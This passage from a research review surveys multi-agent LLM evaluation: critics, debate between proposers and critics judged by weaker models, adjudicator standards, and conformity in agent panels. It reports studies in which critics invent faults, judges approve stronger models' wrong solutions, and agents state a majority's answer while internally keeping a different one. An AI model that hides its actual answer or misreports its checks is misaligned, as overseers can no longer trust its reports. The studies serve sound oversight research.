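The rulings depend heavily on the adjudicator's standards. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates on free will under each of three settings, with an empiricist agent facing a supernaturalist one and o4-mini playing every role. The empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored only logic or both logic and ethics. When it scored only ethics, by a duty-based standard, the supernaturalist won with similar arguments. The experiment can't show which rulings were right, since the question has no known answer, but it does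 show that "valid" and "unresolved" mean little unless the record also states the adjudicator's standard.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers, gives its moderator a similar choice of "valid", "deflected" and "unclear". Before the moderator rules, the skeptic reads a reply made on the paper's behalf and must either sharpen its concern or concede. A concession closes the matter without a ruling. That saves work when the reply is good, but it would have missed the bug that Qiu and Gill's critic gave up on.

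The system in *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) ends each discussion with a packet containing the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision. On 40 non-routine tasks, it scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate. However, it scored 0.60 points lower than a single agent on overall quality and used about 62 times as many tokens. Most of those tokens presumably went to the long discussion rather than the packet, so a system that uses fewer tokens could still record reopening conditions, which serve the same purpose as the "what would settle it" field after the decision is made.

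### Recording what the reply did

An adjudicator's ruling depends on its opinion of the arguments. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recorded whether the reply addressed what the critic had asked for, which is a narrower question. In their system, one agent proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results and a critic challenges them. A separate judge model then split the critiques into 332 demands and labelled the proposer's response to each. The researchers instructed the judge not to consider which side was scientifically right.

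| Label | What the proposer did | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdrew, corrected or weakened its claim | 61% |
| Answered | Gave a reason or evidence, or stated grounds for refusing | 27% |
| Partial | Met only some of the demand | 9% |
| Dropped | Never took it up | 3% |

The proposer rarely ignored the critic, but its 61% concession rate is harder to interpret, because a proposer would concede often whether it was correcting real mistakes or giving in to any challenge. Nobody knows the correct explanations for these experiments, so we can't tell from the labels which it was doing.

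Byun and colleagues also reran the system several times from the same starting hypotheses. Without critique, the repeated runs always arrived at the same biological mechanisms, according to their main judge model. With one round of critique, between 58% and 76% of the matched hypotheses described different mechanisms between runs. The critic changed the results but didn't reliably steer the proposer towards any one explanation. The label "conceded" therefore only describes the exchange, and a developer who uses it should still check whether the objection was sound.

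### Taking severity out of the critic's hands

A critic that sets the severity of its own objections can exaggerate it, and a lenient judge can let a serious fault pass. Wahi's untested Challenger design would avoid both problems by fixing score caps in advance.

The design also has an Examiner and an Advocate. The Examiner first lists what the code does, such as which resources it opens and whether it releases them, and may not score the code or comment on its quality. The Advocate argues for the highest score this list supports, while the Challenger argues the case against. The adjudicator checks the Challenger's findings against the same list and can set aside a speculative one if the Advocate points to real test coverage. The adjudicator must write out its reasoning before giving any scores.

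The Challenger does not set the consequences of its findings, but one verified finding can still determine the result. The overall score may not exceed any individual score of 3 or below, so a resource leak that caps robustness at 2 also caps the overall score at 2, however good the rest of the code is. Whether that is too harsh depends entirely on how well the developer chose the caps.

The design needs four model calls instead of one. Wahi warns that the Advocate and Challenger might fail to address each other's arguments, and that the adjudicator might then give the same lenient verdict despite a well-reasoned transcript.

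### Scoring credibility at Slack

The messaging company Slack uses a critic when investigating security alerts. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (2025) describes a director agent that sends questions to four expert agents, each with its own data sources, and a critic that gives each of their findings a credibility score between 0 and 1. In one investigation, an expert judged that a process handled its credentials securely, but the critic detected a credential exposed in the command line. The director then redirected the investigation, and Slack's staff referred the problem to the team responsible.

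The scoring guide in Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (2026) ties each score to a kind of evidence. A finding needs several sources and no contradictory signs to reach 0.9. One corroborating source puts it between 0.7 and 0.89, and a finding with no evidence or evidence the expert misread scores below 0.3. This gives the scores a more definite meaning than a model's general sense of confidence. The critic can open the database query behind a finding and read the data it returned, so it doesn't have to rely on the expert's summary. The score doesn't measure severity, so a trivial fact with good support can receive 0.95.

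Of 170,000 findings, the critic placed 37.7% in the top band and scored 25.8% below 0.5, the threshold for "plausible". The director works from a timeline that includes only credible findings, so a low score can hide a true finding from the director. Slack acknowledges that the critic, itself a language model, could create false assurance. To guard against this, Slack uses a stronger model for the critic than for the experts, limits the critic to judging the findings submitted to it, and makes it fit the credible ones into a consistent timeline. Slack doesn't compare the critic's scores with those of human analysts, so these figures don't show how often the critic is right.

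## Does adding a critic make judgments more accurate?

Testing whether a critic improves a panel's verdicts requires comparing them with an outside standard. For written text, this is usually a set of human ratings, as the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes. For code and puzzles, it can be a hidden test or a known solution. Experiments using both kinds of standard have found large gains from adding a critic, but the gains depend on the critic's quality and how the judge uses its objections.

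### The devil's advocate in DEBATE

In *DEBATE*, Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024) reported an early success. They added a Critic to a model that scores summaries and chatbot replies, which they called the Scorer. They instructed the Critic to play devil's advocate and "criticize the score as much as possible". A third agent, the Commander, carried messages between the two and kept a record of the exchange. If the Critic answered "NO ISSUE", the exchange ended. Otherwise, the Scorer read the criticism and gave a new score, up to a fixed number of rounds. The Critic only advised, and the Scorer's last score was final.

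Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and human ratings on two datasets, SummEval (summaries) and Topical-Chat (conversations). A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Method | SummEval, GPT-3.5 | SummEval, GPT-4 | Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 | Topical-Chat, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer (G-Eval) | 0.387 | 0.533 | 0.399 | 0.616 |
| Scorer with neutral critic | 0.350 | 0.507 | 0.368 | 0.656 |
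| Scorer with devil's advocate | 0.472 | 0.597 | 0.499 | 0.735 |

The neutral critic is the most informative comparison because that system differs from DEBATE only in the Critic's instructions. It did worse than a single scorer in three of the four columns. A second agent alone was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on telling the Critic to attack the score. Kim and colleagues also tried weakly and moderately negative critics, and found that agreement with humans improved as the Critic became harsher.

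Some of the gap may come from extra revision. A neutral critic probably accepts a score sooner, which ends the exchange and gives the Scorer fewer chances to reconsider. DEBATE's results improved with more rounds until the fourth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the agents' arguments, so the results don't show how many of the Critic's complaints were sound.

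Later results are mixed. *CourtEval* (2025), which uses a critic and a defender, reports substantially better results than earlier methods on the same two collections. Code review was worse with the first version of Qiu and Gill's critic than with a single reviewer. A strict critic can also make subjective scores less accurate.

### A strong critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether a critic helps a weak model recognise a stronger model's mistakes. This matters in training, where a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the stronger model for bad reasoning.

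In the main set-up, a strong model (the proposer) writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and agrees or disagrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, called *consultancy*, has no critic, and the proposer defends its solution alone. In both conditions, the judge sees the whole problem and the solution. Some earlier debate experiments hid a text from the judge, so the debaters could help just by quoting it.

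The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which come with hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution must match the hidden answer grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues report *macro-F1*, the average of a judge's F1 score for identifying correct solutions and its F1 score for identifying incorrect ones. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

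| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate | Macro-F1 gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 19.2% | 8.3% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30.3% | 19.3% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | +1.4 |
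| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 |

(The two kinds of figure cover slightly different sets of problems, which is why they disagree in the last row.)

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing approvals of wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases. Rejections of correct solutions barely changed.

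The first row probably overstates the benefit. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and check the code itself, which led Qwen3.5-35B to reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

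Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved, and both failed for the other two.

Judging by the published error rates, the benefit of adding a critic depends heavily on how accurate the critic is. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution were wrong on 22%, 24% and 37% of solutions. The critics' own verdicts were wrong on about 11%, 9% and 22%. After the debate, the judges were wrong on 12%, 8% and 19%, which made them about as accurate as the critics. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly, without running the judge. The experiment keeps the weaker judge because it studies how to supervise models that are stronger than their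 supervisors. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was wrong more often (20%) than the judge was on its own (17%), so adopting the critic's verdicts would not have made the judge more accurate.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. The three judges whose accuracy improved did their own checking in at least 78% of cases in every condition. For the weaker judges, a critic seems to have replaced checking instead of prompting it. No human verified these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

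In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch an error it had missed on its own. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program ruled out only values of *s* below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs from the problem statement, found no errors and approved it. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

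A gpt-oss judge approved a faulty program despite an equally good objection. The critic had correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge's reply included a table of checks, which wrongly listed a special case for 0 in the program. Its stated confidence in the approval was 0.99.

With only five pairings, other explanations remain possible. The three that improved are also the most capable, and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of the same work, describes the split as a capability threshold that the judge must reach.

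### One critique or a longer debate

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and macro-F1 did not change measurably.

The short version is also cheap. With Qwen3.5-122B, one critique and a verdict took about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with 38,000 for consultancy and 60,000 for full debate. The judge was wrong on 11.3% of problems with the single critique and 19.5% with consultancy. The two logic pairings show the same pattern, so the critic's advantage over one-sided advocacy doesn't come from giving the judge more text. (These results concern verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals might still be useful for training the debaters.)

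Using a better judge can be an alternative to adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while under debate it stayed at about 0.83. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant, although a single critique still beat showing the judge only the solution by about 6 points.

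### How critics miss faults

Claude Opus also reviewed the critics' reasoning in four of the five pairings. When a critic's verdict was correct, the critic had re-derived the result in 95% to 100% of the reviewed cases. When a critic approved a wrong solution, it had checked the solution within the proposer's framing in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases. In a logic puzzle, for example, such a critic confirms that the answer follows the proposer's rule but doesn't test whether the rule fits the worked examples.

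A judge made the same mistake in one puzzle. The proposer claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge checked several rows against this description, found that they matched, and approved an answer with 165 wrong cells. It never tested the claim on the worked example that contradicted it.

This pattern suggests asking critics for a test the proposer hasn't already run. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for counterexamples, independent tests and statements of which premise would change the verdict, rather than for disagreement itself.

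### How critics invent faults

Critics also report faults that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) documented this problem in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's programs, described them, and then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did. But longer critiques, which tended to catch more real bugs, also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

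McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

*quality score + length bonus × number of passages criticised*

A second model, trained on the contractors' ratings, supplied the quality score. The higher the bonus, the more points the selected critiques make and the less cautious they are. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

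Elasky and colleagues published newer results in 2026. The percentages below are calculated from the shares of right and wrong verdicts they reported for each critic.

| Critic | Task | Correct solutions it objected to | Wrong solutions it approved | Share of its objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 1% | 22% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 3% | 51% | 8% |
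| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% | 33% |

All five critics were more likely to approve a wrong solution than to object to a correct one. Two of them missed about half of the wrong solutions. Still, a third of Qwen3.5-35B's objections were false, so a judge that accepted every objection from it would have rejected many correct solutions.

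False objections were rarer on the logic puzzles, perhaps because a made-up rule can be quickly checked against the worked examples. In code, a critic can write a convincing but wrong account of what a program does. One critic traced a correct program, left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 when the right answer was 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown that the critic was wrong.

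### Critics who object because they were told to

DEBATE's Critic was instructed to attack the score, while the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were free to agree. For the programming tasks, they were told that they would lose if they disputed a solution that the judge found correct. Social psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between a devil's advocate and someone who really disagrees.

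Kim and colleagues based DEBATE on work by MacDougall and Baum (1997), who recommended devil's advocates to avoid groupthink in focus groups. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters in human groups stimulated more and better ideas than people assigned to dissent. This finding may not carry over to language models. Nemeth's team measured the ideas a group produced, whereas a panel of judges needs to reach correct verdicts, and in DEBATE the harshest instructions gave the best results.

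It's also unclear what sincerity would mean for a model, so a more practical question is whether the critic could have agreed. If it could, its objection is some evidence of a fault. If it objects to everything, the judge learns something only by checking what the objection says. A critic assigned to object is therefore a poor match for a judge like gpt-oss-20B, which tended to summarise objections without checking them. A direct test would give the same judge the same tasks with both kinds of critic, and would also vary whether the judge knows which kind it is reading. None of the experiments above did this.

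### D3: advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) uses opposing advocates instead of a critic. The task is to choose the better of two answers, and each answer has its own advocates, who are told to persuade, not to be fair. A judge scores both sides' arguments on criteria such as accuracy and reasoning. Five jurors with different personas, including a retired ethics professor and a social worker, then read the transcript and vote.

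D3 has two versions. In MORE, three advocates per answer write at the same time, and the system merges their arguments into one defence. In SAMRE, one advocate per answer argues over several rounds, until the judge's scores settle or the budget runs out. The main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo for every role. The table shows agreement with human preferences on three benchmarks, and the average number of tokens per comparison for the first benchmark.

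| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

By these counts, MORE uses 3.6 times as many tokens as a single judge, and SAMRE uses 5.5 times as many (4.65 in the paper's text). MORE is clearly more efficient, since SAMRE uses 1,600 more tokens to gain only about one point.

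Harrasse and colleagues report large gains but don't show that the debate caused them. When they tested smaller juries on MT-Bench, one juror without a persona agreed with humans 72.5% of the time, five such jurors 81.3%, and five with personas 85.1%. The one-juror figure is identical to that for a single judge with no debate. Either the juror read the advocates' arguments and gained nothing from them, or it didn't read them and these tests never measured their effect. In both cases, the measured improvement came from enlarging the jury and adding personas. Its size is surprising, because the five jurors are copies of one model, and Kohli found that even nine different models add little to one another.

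D3's lead over ChatEval also nearly disappeared when the evaluators ran on a different model, Llama-3-70B. On 100 MT-Bench questions, D3's MORE scored 73.9% and ChatEval scored 73.1%, a difference of less than one question. A single judge scored 68.3%.

Harrasse and colleagues support the design with two mathematical claims. One is that the estimated gap between the two answers converges on the true gap as the debate continues. Their model counts the rounds in which the judge's scores moved further apart. Its starting assumption is equivalent to one round in which they did and one in which they didn't. If the scores moved further apart in *w* of *r* rounds, the estimated gap is (*w* + 1)/(*r* + 2). Three such rounds out of four give 4/6, or 0.67, whether the scores moved apart by one point or by fifty. More rounds make this estimate more certain, but the theorem assumes that it approaches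 the true gap, so it can't rule out that a persuasive advocate leads the judge to the wrong answer.

The other claim is that using several advocates per answer, and counting the best argument on each side, always widens the expected gap between the scores. The theorem assumes that the better answer tends to receive higher scores, but this isn't enough to guarantee a wider gap. Suppose a single advocate's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1 for the better answer, and anywhere between 0 and 1 for the worse one. The average absolute gap is then 0.33. With the best of two advocates on each side, it falls to 0.24, because the worse answer's score has more room to improve. The proof works only if extra advocates help the better answer at least as much as the worse one. The theorem also doesn't exactly describe MORE, which merges the arguments instead of picking the best.

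### What a fair test needs

A critic uses tokens that a developer could use in other ways, so a fair test gives the system without a critic the same budget, for example by taking several verdicts from the same judge or using a stronger one. With the tokens that one MORE verdict uses, a developer could get three single-judge verdicts and take a vote, but D3's main comparison doesn't include that option. Elasky and colleagues tested adding a second consultant, which did not significantly improve one judge and made another worse. But each consultant wrote and defended its own solution, so the judge never got a second opinion on the same solution.

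Such a test would also replace the critic with a neutral second judge that uses the same model, sees the same material and has the same number of rounds. Kim and colleagues came closest to this with their neutral critic. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree or disagree, which makes it close to a neutral second judge. That study shows the value of a second opinion from a stronger model, but not whether an instruction to find fault adds anything.

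False objections must be counted separately, which requires a test set that includes correct answers. Qwen3.5-35B catches 63% of wrong solutions and Qwen3.5-122B catches 73%, so the smaller model would look nearly as good a critic if every program contained a bug. But it raises false objections to correct programs more than three times as often.

All of these comparisons also depend on an accurate answer key. Elasky and colleagues ran earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Their judges approved 90% of the programs the benchmark marked wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blamed the benchmark, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the hidden test accepted only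 nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval of them was recorded as a mistake.

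## Does an objection survive discussion?

When the judges on a panel read one another's verdicts, an objection can disappear before anyone counts the votes. Suppose the critic in the kidney example reads the other judges' scores of 4, 4 and 5 and raises its own from 1 to 4. The mean, the median and the majority vote now all pass the answer, and so does a veto rule, because no judge still objects.

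The critic might have changed its score in one of three ways. It might still give a 1 if asked privately, but report the majority's score to the panel. It might have adopted the others' score without learning anything new. Or another judge might have persuaded it by quoting the medicine's label, which lists the same dose for patients with kidney disease. Only the quotation gives the panel a better reason for its verdict, but the final scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5 in all three cases.

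### The critical withholding rate

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model how these behaviours affect a team choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, and the other agents see only the statement. The model has four rates:

| Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Withholding, *c* | Probability that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer |
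| Internalization, *a* | Probability that an agent who does so also adopts that answer privately |
| Reconsideration, *ρ* | Probability that an agent who states its own answer reconsiders it when everyone it can see disagrees (if only half disagree, the probability is half as large) |
| Correction, *r* | Probability that an agent who reconsiders ends up with the right answer |

Suppose nearly all the agents are wrong. An agent with the right answer withholds it with probability *c*, and an agent that withholds its answer then adopts the wrong one with probability *a*. Withholding therefore reduces the number of agents with the right answer by a fraction *ca* on average.

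With probability 1 − *c* the agent states its answer instead. This can cost the right side a member too, because the agent may reconsider and end up wrong, with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*). But its statement also prompts wrong agents to reconsider. If each agent sees *q* statements, one right statement raises a wrong agent's chance of reconsidering by *ρ*/*q*, and on average *q* agents see it. One statement therefore leads to *ρ* reconsiderations, and *ρr* of them reach the right answer. The difference between this gain and the loss is the net correction rate:

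*g = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)*

The right minority grows if (1 − *c*)*g* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

*c\* = g / (g + a)*

For example, if *ρ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.7, then *g* is 0.2. With *a* at 0.3, the critical rate is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If agents withhold 20% of the time, every 100 right agents gain 16 through open dissent and lose 6 through internalization, so the minority grows. If they withhold 60% of the time, they gain 8 and lose 18, and the minority dies out. (These counts ignore a delay of one round before other agents react, which affects the speed but not the threshold.)

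Under the formula, a sound objection can be lost in two ways. The agents who see the fault may not mention it, or they may mention it to agents who don't become more accurate when they reconsider. If *r* is one half or less, a small correct minority can't grow even when no agent withholds anything. But if agents never internalize what they say, *c\** is 1, so withholding alone can't make a wrong consensus permanent.

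Above the critical rate, a team can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start with it. The derivation also assumes a large team in which each agent sees at least three others, so it is only a rough guide for a panel of four.

### Telling agents to state their dissent

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, using teams of five agents that chose between two job candidates. The stronger candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes that brought the count they could see to 4–3 for the weaker candidate, while up to three "informed" agents could see 5–4 for the stronger. In each of three rounds, every agent stated a recommendation and could disclose one private finding. The researchers collected each agent's private answer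 in a separate call.

The researchers compared three conditions. One instruction asked for honesty and told agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Another told them that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them partly on cohesion. The third condition added no instruction. Withholding was lowest under the honesty instruction and highest under the cohesion instruction. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less discussion improved accuracy. Discussion improved accuracy more with the honesty instruction.

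Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others, but they stayed above their critical rates under all three instructions because they internalized the majority's answer so often. Discussion helped more when the researchers turned reasoning off or down, in all six models where they did this. The reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice, which kept the decisive evidence from the team. A critic built on a stronger reasoning model might therefore be better at finding faults but drop its objections more easily.

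In a further test with four models, the researchers nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion by replacing the agents' public answers with the visible majority's answer. Replacing them with the agents' private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private. An instruction to be honest can't do much for an agent that has also changed its private answer.

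The estimated withholding rate probably overstates hidden dissent because it counts every round in which an agent moves to the majority's answer, even when new evidence persuaded it. The model also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private findings reached the group, and its equations have no term for evidence.

The kind of evidence agents hold also seems to affect whether they speak up. Withholding was lowest on a test where each private clue ruled out one option, and highest on a medical test where most clues were neutral. None of the agents was a critic, but the pattern suggests that a critic that can point to a checkable fault is more likely to keep its objection than one that has only a general doubt.

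### Why agreement is weak evidence

An agent may also change its answer simply because someone asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents answering multiple-choice questions. They used the 1,040 questions on which the agents' first answers differed, for a total of 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions: with no information about its peers, with its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning.

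With no peer information, 37% of the pairs changed. A developer who saw only the discussion would probably have attributed many of those changes to the other agents. Of the 3,277 pairs that stayed the same in this control condition, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the peers' answers were shown without reasoning. Another 487 stayed the same in both conditions and switched only when the reasoning was also shown.

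| When the agent changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again, with no peer information | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Every change in the last two rows made an agent agree with at least one peer. About a third of these changes corrected a mistake, about a third introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The number of agents that came to agree therefore doesn't show whether the discussion helped or harmed. To find that out, a developer has to know which answers were right and what the agents would have done without the discussion.

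The two effects cancelled out in the group's verdict. Across all 4,900 sampled questions, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the majority on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

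A single correct peer had little influence on agents' answers. Hao and colleagues showed agents constructed answers from four peers. The agents were right in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A critic that offers only a different verdict is in roughly the same position as the single correct peer.

Adding a reason makes a verdict more persuasive, even when the verdict is wrong. On questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% when the answer came with a plausible but false explanation. Adding the explanation raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. So an agent's report that an argument persuaded it is not enough to show that the argument was good.

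Hao and colleagues also used a prompt to encourage independence in the agents most likely to switch. It reduced both harmful and beneficial switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Mansuri and colleagues' honesty instruction succeeded, but their task was different. In their hiring task, a silent agent might be hiding evidence that nobody else has, whereas Hao and colleagues' agents all read the same question. Protecting dissent probably helps most when the dissenter has noticed or knows something the others don't.

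The 37% rate applies only to GPT-4o on these questions. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a developer would need to measure it for each model on a panel.

### What remains after an agent gives in

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four open-weight models for traces of the answer an agent had abandoned. Their questions required an unstated intermediate step. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

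Ni and Zou checked whether the agent's internal activity still represented Spain if it now answered Rome. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal state is preparing it to produce. Their score is the share of readings in which the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words, minus the same share for an unrelated entity. A score of zero means the original step ranked there no more often than the unrelated entity. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

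| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace score, visible | Trace score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the original step when their first answer was hidden. So a model can compute the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one. Ni and Zou stress that this doesn't show the agent believes its first answer. Strengthening the representation of the original step sometimes brought the original answer back in the two Qwen models but had no effect in the other two.

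Reading these traces doesn't improve voting. When three copies of each model debated freely, first-round votes based on the internal readings were no more accurate than the agents' stated answers. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which developers who use a model through an API usually don't have.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in about eleven times as often when it couldn't see its first answer, but Llama gave in less often, so the effect depends on the model. A developer designing a panel can easily test whether a critic is more likely to maintain its objection when it can see what it originally wrote.

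### Correct minorities in medical panels

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a right answer appears in a discussion and is then lost. The researchers ran an automated auditor alongside six medical systems in which language models play specialists, on 14,400 cases from six collections of questions, some with images.

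An incorrect majority overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of the audited cases. In one, an agent playing a radiologist correctly reported that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal. The model writing the joint conclusion kept the majority's reading.

The 5.11% figure understates how often a correct minority loses, because its denominator includes cases with no correct minority. The suppression rate at individual decision points rose from just under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Later rounds may themselves make suppression more likely, but the cases that reach them are also probably harder.

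Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In another case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The model summarising their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A critic could have objected to any of the three arguments, but a vote count would have shown unanimity.

The auditor's figures are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures it had reported and 200 results it had judged clean. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found 6 that it had missed. The sample covered ten kinds of failure, so the error rate for suppressed minorities alone could be higher or lower.

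### When debating judges beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, found that letting judges debate often gives better verdicts than taking a majority vote. Seven copies of a model judged each item separately, then read one another's responses and judged again. They repeated this until all seven agreed. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, a majority vote decided the verdict.

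Debate was more accurate than an initial majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, less accurate in 6 and equal in 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six tests, by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The largest change was a drop for Llama-3.1-8B, from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning tasks. Many of the other differences are smaller than the stated margins of error, so the results support debate for some models more than for judges in general.

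Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that debate is more accurate than the initial vote. It treats each judge as choosing among possible interpretations of the task, one of which is correct, and makes these assumptions:

- Judges are more likely to answer correctly under the correct interpretation than under any other.
- The task itself fits the correct interpretation best.
- No judge rules out any interpretation from the start.
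- Once the interpretation is fixed, the judges' responses are independent.
- At least one judge's first response fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

The independence assumption is the hardest to accept, since judges in a debate read and reuse one another's arguments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying and shared biases can violate it.

One good first response also doesn't guarantee that the others will follow it. In the paper's formula, a judge multiplies the likelihoods of all the responses it has read. Suppose there are two interpretations, and each response is twice as likely under the one it supports. One right response and six wrong ones then favour the wrong interpretation by 2⁶ to 2, or 32 to 1. The judge's own reading of the task would have to outweigh those odds, and the paper's assumptions don't guarantee that it does.

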